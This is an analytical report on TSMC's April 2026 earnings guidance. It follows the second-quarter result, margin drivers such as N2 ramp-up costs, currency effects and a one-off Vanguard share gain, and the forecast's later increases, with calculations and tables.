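# TSMC's April 2026 forecast: second-quarter guidance, full-year outlook and what followed

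## What TSMC does and how it forecasts its sales

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest foundry, a company that makes chips that other companies design. It makes most of the advanced chips that train and run AI models. On its 16 April earnings call (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026), TSMC raised its forecast of revenue growth for the year from "close to 30%" to "above 30%" in US dollars. It also forecast second-quarter revenue of $39.0–40.2 billion and said its capital spending on factories and equipment would be toward the high end of $52–56 billion.

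### The foundry business and its customers

TSMC started in 1987 in Hsinchu, Taiwan, with a promise never to design or sell chips under its own name. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC calls this the "pure-play" foundry model and credits it with the rise of "fabless" companies, which design chips but own no factory (or "fab"). The promise is commercially valuable because a chip designer would hesitate to give its plans to a rival. In 2025 the company made 12,682 different products for 534 customers. Its fabs could process the equivalent of more than 17 million 12-inch wafers a year. A wafer is a disc of silicon that carries many chips.

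TSMC estimates that it earned 40% of its industry's revenue in 2025, up from 34% in 2024. It uses a broad definition of the industry, which it calls "Foundry 2.0", that includes packaging, testing and companies such as Intel that manufacture their own designs, but excludes memory. Its share of contract manufacturing alone would be higher.

TSMC's ten largest customers accounted for 68% of its revenue in 2022 and 76% in 2024, according to its 2024 annual report. Its *2025Q4 Consolidated Financial Statements* list two customers, labeled A and B, that each accounted for at least 10% of revenue. Customer A spent 727 billion New Taiwan dollars (NT$) in 2025, and its share of revenue rose to 19% from 12% the year before. Customer B's spending rose only slightly, to NT$645 billion, and its share fell from 22% to 17%.

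Customer A is almost certainly Nvidia, which designs the most widely used AI chips, and customer B is almost certainly Apple. The Asia Business Daily's *Driven by Surging Demand for AI GPUs* identifies customer A as Nvidia, and PCGamesN's *Nvidia beats Apple to become chipmaker TSMC's biggest customer* quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that "Nvidia is TSMC's largest customer now". TSMC does not confirm it, and its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said "We don't discuss that" when Culpium's *Apple is Fighting for TSMC Capacity as Nvidia Takes Center Stage* asked him in January 2026.

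MacRumors' *Nvidia Overtakes Apple as TSMC's Biggest Customer* (2026) reported analysts' estimates that TSMC would receive about $33 billion from Nvidia in 2026, or 22% of its revenue, and $27 billion from Apple, or 18%. Both estimates imply total revenue of around $150 billion, about 23% more than in 2025. That is well below TSMC's own forecast from two weeks earlier, so the estimates may have been out of date.

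### Process nodes and the HPC category

TSMC breaks its revenue down by manufacturing technology and by end use, and both breakdowns come up throughout the discussion of its forecasts.

A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. The names N7, N5, N3 and N2 refer to 7, 5, 3 and 2 nanometers, but the numbers no longer match any one dimension of the chip. Newer nodes have smaller numbers and more densely packed transistors, and chip designers can use the improvement to increase speed or reduce power use. TSMC plans to bring its A14 node into volume production in 2028. It promises that A14 will offer 10–15% more speed than N2 at the same power, or a 25–30% improvement in power at the same speed, with close to 20% more density.

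Older nodes keep selling for years. In the first quarter of 2026, N5 brought in 36% of wafer revenue, N3 25% and N7 13%. Together they made up the 74% that TSMC reported for all its advanced technologies. N2 had entered volume production only in the previous quarter, so it contributed little or nothing. Most AI chips also need advanced packaging, such as TSMC's CoWoS service, which joins processors and stacks of high-bandwidth memory into one unit.

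TSMC breaks down its revenue by end use into five main categories. The largest, high-performance computing (HPC), accounted for 58% of revenue in 2025, compared with 29% for smartphones. HPC includes AI chips as well as chips for PCs, tablets, game consoles, ordinary servers and mobile-network base stations.

In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held on 15 January, chairman and chief executive C.C. Wei said that AI accelerators, a narrower category than HPC, brought in a "high-teens" percentage of revenue in 2025. That is roughly $21–23 billion, or about a third of HPC revenue at most. TSMC defines accelerators as the graphics processors, custom AI chips and memory controllers that data centers use to train and run models. It leaves out central processors (CPUs) because, as Wei explained in April, it cannot tell which of them end up in AI servers.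 AI-dependent revenue is therefore probably between the accelerator and HPC figures.

### Sales as a measure of AI chip supply

Investors and AI researchers watch these sales because TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI chips, whoever designs them. On the January call, Wei said he had asked cloud companies whether they would have enough electricity for their data centers. They told him they had planned for that years ago and that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck". If they were right, the world could add AI computing power only about as fast as TSMC could deliver wafers. TSMC's revenue is one of the few frequently published figures that give some indication of that pace.

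The measure is still rough, because most of the revenue comes from other products and revenue rises with prices as well as volume. Brett Simpson, an analyst at Arete Research, estimated that TSMC's average wafer price rose by around 20% in 2025, for the second year running, partly because customers were moving to more expensive nodes. Wendell Huang agreed that the average price rises with each new node but gave no figure. If Simpson's estimate is right, the number of wafers sold grew by about 13% in 2025, while revenue grew by 35.9%. But wafer counts understate growth in computing power, because a wafer on a newer node carries more of it.

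### The forecasting routine

TSMC reports its results in mid-January, mid-April, mid-July and mid-October. It publishes a written release, then holds a conference call with analysts the same day. On both the January and April 2026 calls, Wendell Huang first reviewed the quarter just ended and gave guidance, the company's own forecast, for the quarter under way. He then discussed profitability and the capital budget, Wei spoke about demand and the outlook for the year, and the analysts asked questions.

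Guidance for the quarter has a fixed form:

- a revenue range in US dollars
- an assumed exchange rate between the US dollar and the NT dollar, in which TSMC keeps its accounts
- a range for gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the chips
- a range for operating margin, the share left after research, sales and administration costs as well

When TSMC quotes a growth rate for the coming quarter, it works from the midpoint of the revenue range.

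The forecast for the year is looser. It consists of a capital budget and a growth rate in US dollars, which TSMC gave in January and April as a phrase without a range. The January release (TSMC, 2026) included the capital budget but not the growth rate, and the April release (TSMC, 2026) included neither. Wei and Huang gave the new figures on the call.

TSMC publishes each month's revenue in NT dollars by about the tenth of the following month. These reports don't include margins or a split by product, but they let anyone calculate a quarter's revenue before the results appear. For the fourth quarter of 2025, TSMC (2025) reported NT$367.47 billion for October and NT$3,130.44 billion for January through October. On 9 January 2026, six days before the earnings call, TSMC (2026) reported NT$3,809.05 billion for the full year. Subtracting the January–October total leaves NT$678.61 billion for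 November and December, and adding October gives NT$1,046.08 billion for the quarter. The official figure was NT$1,046.09 billion. Revenue in US dollars remained uncertain until the results because it depended on the quarter's average exchange rate.

TSMC normally leaves its guidance unchanged until the next call. In the legal notice attached to its April results, TSMC (2026) accepts no duty to update its forecasts unless the law requires it. It also lists events that could make them wrong, such as natural disasters, currency movements and the loss of orders from a major customer.

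### The 2025 base

Growth in 2026 is measured against 2025 revenue, which TSMC rounded to $122 billion on the January call. The four quarterly releases for 2025 give a more exact figure. TSMC published them in April 2025 (TSMC, 2025), July 2025 (TSMC, 2025), October 2025 (TSMC, 2025) and January 2026.

| Quarter of 2025 | Revenue | Change on previous quarter | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
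| First | $25.53 billion | −5.1% | +35.3% |
| Second | $30.07 billion | +17.8% | +44.4% |
| Third | $33.10 billion | +10.1% | +40.8% |
| Fourth | $33.73 billion | +1.9% | +25.5% |
| Full year | $122.43 billion | | +35.9% |

TSMC's revenue for the four quarters of 2025 totaled $122.43 billion, up 35.9% from about $90.1 billion in 2024. In NT dollars, revenue grew by a smaller 31.6% because the NT dollar was stronger on average in 2025 than in 2024.

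TSMC's sales in the first quarter of 2025 were far below those in each of the other three quarters. This lower base makes year-over-year growth look stronger in the first quarter of 2026 than it will from the second quarter on, when sales are compared with higher figures.

The releases also show that TSMC tends to forecast low. The top of its forecast range was $29.2 billion for the second quarter of 2025, $33.0 billion for the third and $33.4 billion for the fourth. Revenue exceeded the top of the range each time, by almost $0.9 billion in the second quarter and by much less in the other two.

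### The January forecast

On 15 January 2026 TSMC forecast that its 2026 revenue would grow by "close to 30%" in US dollars. It expected the Foundry 2.0 industry as a whole to grow by 14%. Growth of exactly 30% would bring TSMC's revenue to $159.2 billion, so the forecast implied slightly less. Wei based the forecast on demand for AI chips and named two risks, tariffs and rising component prices, which could hurt sales of consumer devices.

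TSMC forecast first-quarter revenue of $34.6–35.8 billion. The midpoint, $35.2 billion, was 4% above the previous quarter and 38% above the first quarter of 2025. Together with the full-year forecast, this implied a slowdown to year-over-year growth of no more than about 28% over the remaining three quarters.

The capital budget of $52–56 billion was 27–37% more than the $40.9 billion that the company had spent in 2025.

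Wei also expected total revenue to grow by close to 25% a year on average from 2024 to 2029, and revenue from AI accelerators to grow by a mid-to-high fifties percentage. At 25% a year, total revenue would reach about $275 billion in 2029. Since revenue grew 35.9% in 2025 and was forecast to grow nearly 30% in 2026, reaching that level would require average growth of about 20% a year from 2027 to 2029.

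### The first-quarter result and the April forecast

First-quarter revenue was $35.90 billion, just above the top of the January range. According to TSMC's April release, that was 6.4% more than in the previous quarter and 40.6% more than a year earlier. HPC revenue rose by 20% on the quarter and reached 61% of the total, while smartphone revenue fell by 11%. HPC revenue therefore grew by a larger amount than total revenue did.

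Profitability beat the forecast by more than revenue did. Gross margin was 66.2%, against a forecast of 63–65%, and operating margin was 58.1%, against 54–56%. TSMC said gross margin beat the forecast mainly because of fuller use of its fabs and cost savings. Net profit was NT$572.5 billion, a record (Focus Taiwan, 2026) and 58.3% more than a year earlier. Profit grew much faster than revenue because operating margin was up from 48.5% in the first quarter of 2025.

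The table below sets the forecast that TSMC issued with these results beside the one from January.

| | 15 January 2026 | 16 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue for the quarter under way | $34.6–35.8 billion (first quarter) | $39.0–40.2 billion (second quarter) |
| Midpoint against the previous quarter | +4% | +10% |
| Midpoint against a year earlier | +38% | +32% |
| Assumed exchange rate | NT$31.6 to the US dollar | NT$31.7 to the US dollar |
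| Gross margin for the quarter | 63–65% | 65.5–67.5% |
| Operating margin for the quarter | 54–56% | 56.5–58.5% |
| Tax rate for 2026 | 17–18% | 17–18% (about 20% in the second quarter) |
| Revenue growth in 2026, in US dollars | close to 30% | above 30% |
| Capital budget for 2026 | $52–56 billion | toward the high end of $52–56 billion |

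## The second-quarter forecast and the result

TSMC's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 was at the top of the range it forecast in April, and its gross and operating margins beat the forecast. Net profit grew faster than revenue, partly because of a gain on shares in another chipmaker. In the third quarter, the cost of starting up the N2 node slightly lowered gross margin.

### The forecast line by line

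TSMC forecast second-quarter revenue of $39.0–40.2 billion, a narrow range with each end 1.5% from the midpoint of $39.6 billion. Revenue in that range would mean growth of 8.6–12.0% from the previous quarter and 29.7–33.7% from a year earlier.

One trade report misprinted the upper end as $42 billion. That figure would put the midpoint at $40.5 billion, 13% above the first quarter, but TSMC forecast a 10% increase.

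At the midpoint of its guidance, TSMC expected second-quarter sales to grow 10% from the previous quarter, up from 6.4% in the first quarter. Year-over-year growth would still slow from 40.6% to 32%, because sales in 2025 had been higher in the second quarter than in the first. To match the 40.6% rate, TSMC would have needed second-quarter sales of $42.3 billion.

TSMC assumed an exchange rate of NT$31.7 to the US dollar, almost the same as the first quarter's average of NT$31.59 (TSMC, 2026). This assumption affects the forecast margins but not the revenue range, which is in US dollars.

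TSMC forecast a gross margin of 65.5–67.5% and an operating margin of 56.5–58.5%. At the midpoints, it would keep $26.3 billion of its $39.6 billion in revenue after the direct cost of making the chips, and $22.8 billion after also paying for research, sales and administration. TSMC had allowed about $3.6 billion, or 9% of revenue, for those other expenses, which turned out to be more than it needed.

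The last item in the second-quarter forecast was a tax rate of around 20%, although TSMC still expected 17–18% for the full year. Taiwan charges an extra tax on profits that a company keeps rather than pays out to shareholders, and TSMC had to book that tax in the second quarter. If profit were the same in every quarter, the other three would need an average rate of roughly 16–17% to bring the year to 17–18%. The tax reduces net profit but not the gross or operating margin, because companies calculate both before tax.

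### Following the quarter month by month

TSMC reports monthly revenue in NT dollars, so comparing it with the forecast requires a conversion. At NT$31.7 to the US dollar, the forecast range of $39.0 billion to $40.2 billion is NT$1,236 billion to NT$1,274 billion, with a midpoint of NT$1,255 billion.

On 8 May TSMC (2026) reported April revenue of NT$410.73 billion. To reach its forecast range for the quarter, it then needed an average of NT$413–432 billion a month in May and June, slightly more than in April. On 10 June TSMC (2026) reported May revenue of NT$416.98 billion, so it needed NT$409–447 billion in June. On 13 July TSMC (2026) reported June revenue of NT$442.68 billion, close to the upper end of the amount needed.

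| 2026 | Revenue | Change on previous month or quarter | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | NT$410.73 billion | −1.1% | +17.5% |
| May | NT$416.98 billion | +1.5% | +30.1% |
| June | NT$442.68 billion | +6.2% | +67.9% |
| Second quarter | NT$1,270.38 billion | +12.0% | +36.0% |

The total uses the more exact monthly figures in TSMC's *2026 Monthly Revenue* (2026). Dividing it by 31.7 gives $40.08 billion, about nine-tenths of the way up the forecast range. So three days before the earnings call, readers could tell that revenue was almost certainly near or above the top of the forecast.

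The quarter's actual exchange rate was still uncertain. Revenue of NT$1,270.38 billion would fall within the forecast range at any average rate from about NT$31.60 to NT$32.57 to the dollar. The actual average was about NT$31.60, at the low end of those rates, which made the official figure $40.20 billion. Investors could not ask TSMC about margins or profit in the meantime because the company makes no contact with the investment community during its "quiet period", which ran from 6 to 15 July.

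The year-over-year changes in the monthly reports were much less useful than the revenue totals. The year-over-year growth rate nearly quadrupled between April and June 2026, although monthly revenue rose by only 8%, because revenue had fallen over the same months of 2025. Calculated from the published growth rates, 2025 revenue was about NT$350 billion in April, NT$321 billion in May and NT$264 billion in June. The rise from May to June 2026 was still unusual. Sravan Kundojjala, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, noted that it went against the seasonal pattern of the previous four years (Quartz, 2026).

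Once the quarter is over, the actual average exchange rate is a better choice than the assumed rate, which can give the wrong answer when the currency moves sharply, as it did a year earlier. In April 2025, TSMC forecast second-quarter revenue of $28.4–29.2 billion at NT$32.5 to the dollar. DIGITIMES converted this to NT$923–949 billion and compared it with actual revenue of NT$933.79 billion, which was inside the range. But the NT dollar had strengthened to an average of 31.05, and at that rate revenue was $30.07 billion, above the top of the forecast.

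### Why growth differs between the two currencies

TSMC's first-quarter revenue grew by 40.6% in US dollars but by only 35.1% in NT dollars. Customers pay nearly all of their bills in US dollars, and each dollar converted into fewer NT dollars than a year earlier: 31.59 on average, against 32.88. To convert the growth rate, multiply the growth factor in US dollars by the ratio of the two exchange rates:

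1.406 × (31.59 ÷ 32.88) = 1.351

In the second quarter, growth was instead higher in NT dollars (36.0%) than in US dollars (33.7%), according to the company's results release, reprinted in StorageNewsletter's *TSMC* (2026). The gap was much wider in the third quarter, for which *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* (Nordqvist, 2026) reported growth of 50.9% in NT dollars and 41.2% in US dollars.

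| Quarter of 2026 | NT dollars per US dollar | A year earlier | Growth in US dollars | Growth in NT dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 31.59 | 32.88 | 40.6% | 35.1% |
| Second | 31.60 | 31.05 | 33.7% | 36.0% |
| Third | 31.98 | 29.91 | 41.2% | 50.9% |

The exchange rates for the second and third quarters of 2026, and for the third quarter of 2025, are revenue in NT dollars divided by revenue in US dollars. The NT dollar hardly moved during 2026, but the year-on-year comparison changed because the currency had strengthened by 9% between the first and third quarters of 2025.

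US-dollar growth is the better measure of how much more customers are spending. But TSMC reports profit growth in NT dollars, so headlines often mix the two. For example, the 68.7% rise in third-quarter net profit would be about 58% in US dollars.

### What goes into the margin forecast

In TSMC's *Q2 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025), held in July of that year, Wendell Huang listed six factors that determine the company's profitability:

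- developing new nodes and starting up their production
- pricing
- capacity utilization, or how fully TSMC uses its factories
- cost reduction
- technology mix, or how sales divide between nodes with different margins
- the exchange rate

TSMC says it has no control over the last of the six factors. It doesn't publish a formula that combines them, and on its calls it has quantified only a few effects, mainly those of N2, the overseas factories and the exchange rate. It calls the effects of N2 and the overseas factories "margin dilution", meaning the number of percentage points by which they lower its average gross margin.

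**Utilization.** Much of the cost of running a fab is fixed. In its annual report for 2020, TSMC explains that these costs generally don't fall when demand does, and that higher output spreads them over more wafers. Suppose a fab earns 100 in revenue and has costs of 34, of which 20 are fixed, for a gross margin of 66%. If it sells 5% more wafers at the same price, revenue rises to 105 but costs rise only to 34.7, so the margin rises to about 67%. In January, TSMC expected utilization to rise moderately in 2026. By April it had already risen more than expected.

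TSMC tries to cut costs by getting more wafers out of the equipment it already has. Wei said in January that TSMC's own use of AI had helped raise fab productivity, and that an improvement of 1% or 2% was "free to TSMC". The company also shifts production between its N7, N5 and N3 lines so that spare capacity on one node can serve another.

Huang does not attribute TSMC's margins to rising wafer prices alone. When an analyst asked in January about price increases, he also pointed to the other five factors (TrendForce, 2026). On the 16 July earnings call, an analyst suggested that TSMC could charge more now that memory makers were earning higher margins (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Wei replied that "we don't suddenly increase our price", because customers might not survive it. He joked that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin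 and would be happy with 68%, slightly above the 67.7% TSMC had just reached.

Chips cost more to make at TSMC's newer fabs in Arizona and Japan than in Taiwan. The extra cost first had a noticeable effect on gross margin in the second quarter of 2025, when TSMC said it lowered the margin by slightly more than 1 percentage point, mainly because of Arizona. In April 2026 the company repeated its forecast that overseas fabs would lower gross margin by 2–3 points in the early years of their expansion and by 3–4 points later.

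A new node such as N2 usually earns a low margin at first because depreciation, the cost of equipment spread over its years of use, is large compared with sales while production is still growing. N2 is also more expensive to build than earlier nodes. Huang said in January that it required substantially more investment per unit of capacity than N3. He expected total depreciation to rise by a high-teens percentage in 2026, mainly because of N2. In both January and April, he forecast that N2 would start to lower gross margin in the second half and would reduce it by 2–3 percentage points over the full year.

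**N3 reaching the company average.** N3 sales lower TSMC's average gross margin until N3's own margin reaches that average, and raise it afterwards. In January, TSMC forecast that this would happen sometime in 2026, and in April it narrowed the forecast to the second half. N3 entered production in late 2022, so reaching the average would take about four years, partly because the average itself kept rising, from 59.9% in 2025 to 66.2% in the first quarter of 2026. Huang said margins on older nodes are generally very high once TSMC has fully depreciated their equipment. Haas Liu, an analyst at Bank of America, noted that some N3 equipment would be fully depreciated by 2027.

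TSMC earns nearly all of its revenue in US dollars but pays about 75% of its production costs in NT dollars. When the NT dollar strengthens, its revenue is worth less in NT dollars while most of its costs stay the same. By Huang's rule of thumb from July 2025, a 1% rise in the NT dollar lowers gross margin by about 0.4 percentage points.

The size of that effect probably depends on how profitable the company already is. Suppose TSMC sells $100 of chips at NT$32 to the dollar with a gross margin of 60%. Revenue is NT$3,200 and costs are NT$1,280, of which NT$960 is in local currency and the remaining $10 is in US dollars. If the dollar falls 1% to NT$31.68, revenue falls to NT$3,168 but costs fall only to about NT$1,277, so the margin drops 0.3 points to 59.7%. At a margin of 66.5%, the same calculation gives a drop of 0.25 points. This simplified calculation suggests that Huang's figure may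 overstate the effect at 2026 margins.

In April TSMC also warned that conflict in the Middle East was likely to raise the prices of certain chemicals and gases, a cost outside its usual list. Huang said it was too early to quantify the effect on profitability. He didn't mention these costs in July when he went through the factors for the second half.

TSMC's second-quarter gross margin forecast had a midpoint of 66.5%, only 0.3 points above the first-quarter result. The company expected fuller factories and cost savings to outweigh the drag from its overseas fabs, and N2 was not yet lowering the margin significantly. By Huang's rule, the slightly weaker NT dollar that TSMC assumed would contribute another 0.1 points.

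### The result

TSMC announced its second-quarter results on 16 July. Revenue was $40.2 billion, 12.0% more than in the first quarter and 33.7% more than a year earlier. That matched the top of the forecast range and was 1.5% above the midpoint. Gross margin was 67.7% and operating margin was 60.3%.

TSMC said cost savings and slightly higher utilization raised its gross margin, though its overseas fabs partly offset the gain. The NT dollar was 0.3% stronger than the company had assumed, which by itself would have lowered the margin by about 0.1 points.

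Gross margin beat the top of its forecast range by 0.2 points, but operating margin beat the top of its range by 1.8 points. TSMC had forecast a gap of 9 points between the two margins, and the actual gap was 7.4 points. Most of the difference arose because research, sales and administration took a smaller share of revenue than TSMC had allowed for. These operating expenses grew more slowly than revenue, falling from 8.3% of it in the first quarter to 7.8%. Other operating income must have made up the remaining 0.4 points.

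Operating profit was about $24.2 billion, compared with $22.8 billion at the midpoint of the forecast. Roughly a quarter of the extra profit came from higher revenue and three-quarters from higher margins.

The same thing happened throughout the year, as the table shows.

| Quarter of 2026 | Gross margin forecast | Gross margin | Operating margin forecast | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
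| First | 63–65% | 66.2% | 54–56% | 58.1% |
| Second | 65.5–67.5% | 67.7% | 56.5–58.5% | 60.3% |
| Third | 65–67% | 66.4% | 56–58% | 58.7% |
| Fourth | 65–67% | not yet reported | 56.5–58.5% | not yet reported |

For each of the first three quarters, TSMC forecast a gap of 9 percentage points between gross and operating margin, but the actual gap was 7.4–8.1 points. Its operating margin forecasts were therefore likely to be too low even when its gross margin forecasts were accurate. In the third quarter, gross margin was within its forecast range, but operating margin was above its range. TSMC reduced the forecast gap to 8.5 points for the fourth quarter.

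The gross margin forecasts had meanwhile become more accurate. TSMC's *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025) gives a gross margin of 59.5% for that quarter, 2 points above the top of the forecast range. The margin was above the range by 1.3 points in the fourth quarter of 2025, 1.2 points in the first quarter of 2026 and 0.2 points in the second. The exchange rate explains some of the change. In the third quarter of 2025 the NT dollar was about 3% weaker than TSMC had assumed, which by Huang's rule added more than 1 point to the margin. In 2026 the rate was very close to what TSMC had assumed.

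### The gain on Vanguard shares

Net profit for the second quarter was NT$706.56 billion, up 77.4% from a year earlier. The increase overstates the improvement in TSMC's business because the profit includes a NT$63 billion gain on shares in Vanguard International Semiconductor, a smaller Taiwanese foundry. TSMC sold some of these shares at a profit and revalued others at their market price.

Companies record such gains as non-operating income, below operating profit, so the gain added nothing to revenue, gross margin or operating margin. TSMC's non-operating income rose from NT$29 billion in the first quarter to NT$96 billion in the second. Without the Vanguard gain, it would have been about NT$33 billion.

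TSMC said the gain contributed NT$2.24 of the quarter's earnings of NT$27.25 per share. That is about NT$58 billion after tax, and removing it gives a clearer picture of the company's performance:

| Second quarter of 2026 | As reported | Without the Vanguard gain |
|---|---|---|
| Net profit | NT$706.6 billion | about NT$648 billion |
| Earnings per share | NT$27.25 | NT$25.01 |
| Change on a year earlier | +77.4% | +63% |
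| Change on previous quarter | +23.4% | +13% |
| Net profit as a share of revenue | 55.6% | 51.0% |

Growth of 63% is close to the growth of about 65% in operating profit in NT dollars. It is also closer to the analyst consensus of 58.8% that Quartz cited before the results.

The gain may also explain why TSMC's tax rate was lower than forecast. The published figures imply a rate of about 18% of pre-tax profit, compared with the 20% TSMC had expected. Tax on the NT$63 billion gain was only about NT$5 billion, and the rate on the rest of TSMC's profit was about 19%.

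The Vanguard gain also affected the third-quarter comparison. 蘇 (2026) reported in *台積財報速評》Q3優於財測！2奈米占比衝8% 毛利率下滑有原因* that net profit fell from 55.6% of revenue in the second quarter to 51.1% in the third. Most of that drop occurred because the gain did not recur and non-operating income returned to NT$34.6 billion. Operating profit rose by 14.3% over the same period. Excluding the gain, net profit was steady at 50.5%, 51.0% and 51.1% of revenue in the first three quarters.

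### Margins in the second half

In July TSMC forecast that gross margin would fall to 65–67% in the third quarter, with an operating margin of 56–58%. The main reason was the rapid increase in N2 production, which it expected to lower gross margin by about 3–4 points. TSMC expected strong demand and cost savings to offset part of that decline, so the midpoint of its forecast was only 1.7 points below the second-quarter result. It also assumed a weaker Taiwan dollar, at NT$32 to the US dollar, which would raise gross margin by up to 0.5 points under Huang's rule.

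TSMC's April forecast of 2–3 points was an average for the full year, while its July forecast of 3–4 points applied only to the second half. The second half should account for about 57% of 2026 revenue, based on the third-quarter result and the forecast for the fourth. If N2 had no effect in the first half, an effect of 3–4 points in the second half would average about 1.7–2.3 points for the year, roughly in line with the low end of the April forecast. A small N2 effect in the second quarter, when the node made up 3% of wafer revenue, would raise the average slightly.

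Third-quarter gross margin was 66.4%, down 1.3 points and a little above the midpoint of the forecast. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), which includes a Chinese transcript of the October earnings call, reports that TSMC attributed the fall mainly to N2. The exchange rate was almost exactly what the company had assumed, so it can't have been the cause.

By then N2 made up 8% of wafer revenue. At that share, N2 would lower TSMC's gross margin by 3–4 points only if its own margin were about 38–50 points below that of everything else TSMC sells. That implies margins of roughly 70% on the other products and 20–30% on N2. This is a rough estimate, because TSMC's total revenue includes more than wafers and its 3–4 point figure covered the whole half-year. N2's share of sales is probably higher in the fourth quarter, which would make the gap smaller.

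For the fourth quarter, TSMC forecast a gross margin of 65–67% and an operating margin of 56.5–58.5%, assuming an exchange rate of NT$31.8 to the US dollar. The midpoint for gross margin, 66%, was 0.4 percentage points below the third-quarter result. TSMC attributed this to N2 and the overseas fabs, but the slightly stronger NT dollar in its forecast could account for as much as half of the decrease.

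If gross margin reaches that midpoint, the average for 2026 will be about 66.5%, compared with 59.9% in 2025. A weaker NT dollar explains at most 0.8 points of the increase. TSMC hasn't said how much each of the other factors contributed. The 2026 average would also be more than 10 points above the company's long-term target of "56% and higher" across industry upturns and downturns. TSMC raised that target from "53% and higher" in January.

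The overseas fabs reduced TSMC's gross margin less than the company had expected. In October it estimated that cost savings and its greater overall size would limit the reduction in 2026 to close to 2 percentage points, the bottom of its earlier range of 2–3 points. It expects the effect to grow to 3–4 points over the next several years as more US fabs begin production.

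## The full-year growth forecast and its later increases

TSMC raised its forecast of 2026 revenue growth to "above 30%" in April, "slightly above 40%" in July and about 44% in October. Growth of 44% would bring revenue to about $176 billion, $17 billion more than the minimum in its April forecast. Nearly all of the extra revenue falls in the second half of the year, and part of it is still a forecast.

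### The wording in April

On TSMC's April call, Wei expressed strong confidence that 2026 revenue would "now grow by above 30% in US Dollar terms". January's forecast of "close to 30%" had suggested slightly under 30%, but the April wording set a minimum and no upper limit. Each percentage point of growth is about $1.2 billion in revenue, so the new wording could have meant an increase of $1 billion or of $10 billion.

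Sunny Lin, an analyst at UBS, asked how much higher growth could go while supply was so tight. Wei promised "a more precise number" in July. He added that expensive memory had somewhat weakened the PC and smartphone markets, although high-end phones were doing better. Earlier in the call, he had named the conflict in the Middle East as a further uncertainty and said TSMC was planning prudently.

The change from January may have been small. First-quarter revenue was $0.7 billion above the midpoint of TSMC's forecast, which adds almost 0.6 percentage points to annual growth. If "close to 30%" had meant 29.5%, the stronger first quarter alone would have raised the figure to just above 30%. The new wording therefore didn't prove that TSMC expected more from the rest of the year. The company's forecast of 10% growth from the first quarter to the second was better evidence that it did.

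### What growth of 30% implied

The April forecast becomes more informative after subtracting the quarters that TSMC had already reported or forecast. Growth of exactly 30% means revenue of $159.2 billion. After the first quarter's $35.9 billion and the $39.6 billion midpoint for the second, the second half would need to bring in:

159.2 − 35.9 − 39.6 = $83.7 billion

TSMC's revenue was $66.8 billion in the second half of 2025. If full-year growth in 2026 only met the forecast minimum, second-half revenue would grow by about 25%, markedly slower than the roughly 36% implied for the first half. Both figures assume second-quarter revenue at the midpoint of guidance.

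It also meant slower growth from quarter to quarter. To reach $83.7 billion, TSMC's sales needed to rise by only about 3.7% in each of the last two quarters, compared with 6.4% in the first quarter and the 10% it forecast for the second. The table shows what other quarterly growth patterns would have meant for the year, starting from the midpoint of the second-quarter forecast.

| Change on the previous quarter | Growth in 2026 |
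|---|---|
| No change in either quarter | 26.4% |
| +3.7% in both quarters | 30.0% |
| +10.1% and then +1.9%, as in 2025 | 33.6% |
| +10% in both quarters | 36.4% |
| +13.5% in both quarters | 40.0% |

Full-year growth would have been a few points above the minimum if the 2025 pattern had repeated, and in the mid-thirties with two more quarters of growth like the second quarter's. A reader in April therefore had good reason to expect more than 30%. But reaching 40% required two consecutive quarters of faster growth than any since the second quarter of 2025, and nothing in TSMC's published figures indicated that this would happen.

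### The July increase

On 16 July, Wei gave the more precise forecast of growth "slightly above 40%" for the year. TSMC also forecast third-quarter revenue of $44.6–45.8 billion. The midpoint, $45.2 billion, was 12% above second-quarter revenue and 37% above revenue in the third quarter of 2025.

Growth of exactly 40% would bring full-year revenue to $171.4 billion. TSMC's first-half revenue was $76.1 billion, so it needed at least $95.3 billion in the second half, 43% more than a year earlier. Growth would therefore have to speed up from 37% in the first half, whereas April's minimum had implied that it would slow.

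Subtracting the third-quarter midpoint gives a figure that TSMC did not publish, the least it expected in the fourth quarter:

171.4 − 76.1 − 45.2 = $50.1 billion

That would be 11% more than in the third quarter and 49% more than a year earlier. If third-quarter revenue came in at the top of its range instead, fourth-quarter revenue would have to be $49.5 billion. Growth "slightly above" the stated rate would require slightly more. Full-year growth of 41%, for example, would require fourth-quarter revenue of $51.3 billion.

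TSMC's July forecast for full-year revenue was at least $12.2 billion above the minimum in its April forecast. Second-quarter revenue exceeded the midpoint of its guidance by $0.6 billion, so at least $11.6 billion of the increase was revenue that TSMC had not yet earned.

It is hard to tell how much of this TSMC already expected in April. Advanced wafers take months to make, so early in the year the company was already making some of the wafers it would sell in the second half. Its inventory rose by 6 days to 80 days in the first quarter, which it attributed to N2 production and strong demand for N3, and by another 7 days in the second quarter, mainly because of N2. TSMC also plans its capacity with customers well in advance and said in July that it had a very good idea of their production plans.

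On the other hand, Wei said in April that customers were still increasing the amounts they wanted and that TSMC was trying to bring forward its equipment deliveries. Some of the July increase probably reflected orders and capacity that TSMC could not count on three months earlier. A reasonable guess is that in April it expected full-year growth in the mid-thirties percent, but it has given no figure to confirm this.

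Wei was still cautious about consumer products in July. He said rising component prices and the uncertain economy were a challenge for price-sensitive parts of the market, and again described TSMC's planning as prudent. The forecast still rose by about ten percentage points because demand for AI chips outweighed that weakness.

### Third-quarter revenue

TSMC's third-quarter forecast was equivalent to NT$1,427–1,466 billion at the assumed rate of NT$32 to the US dollar. To reach the midpoint, TSMC needed to average NT$482 billion in revenue a month, 9% more than in June.

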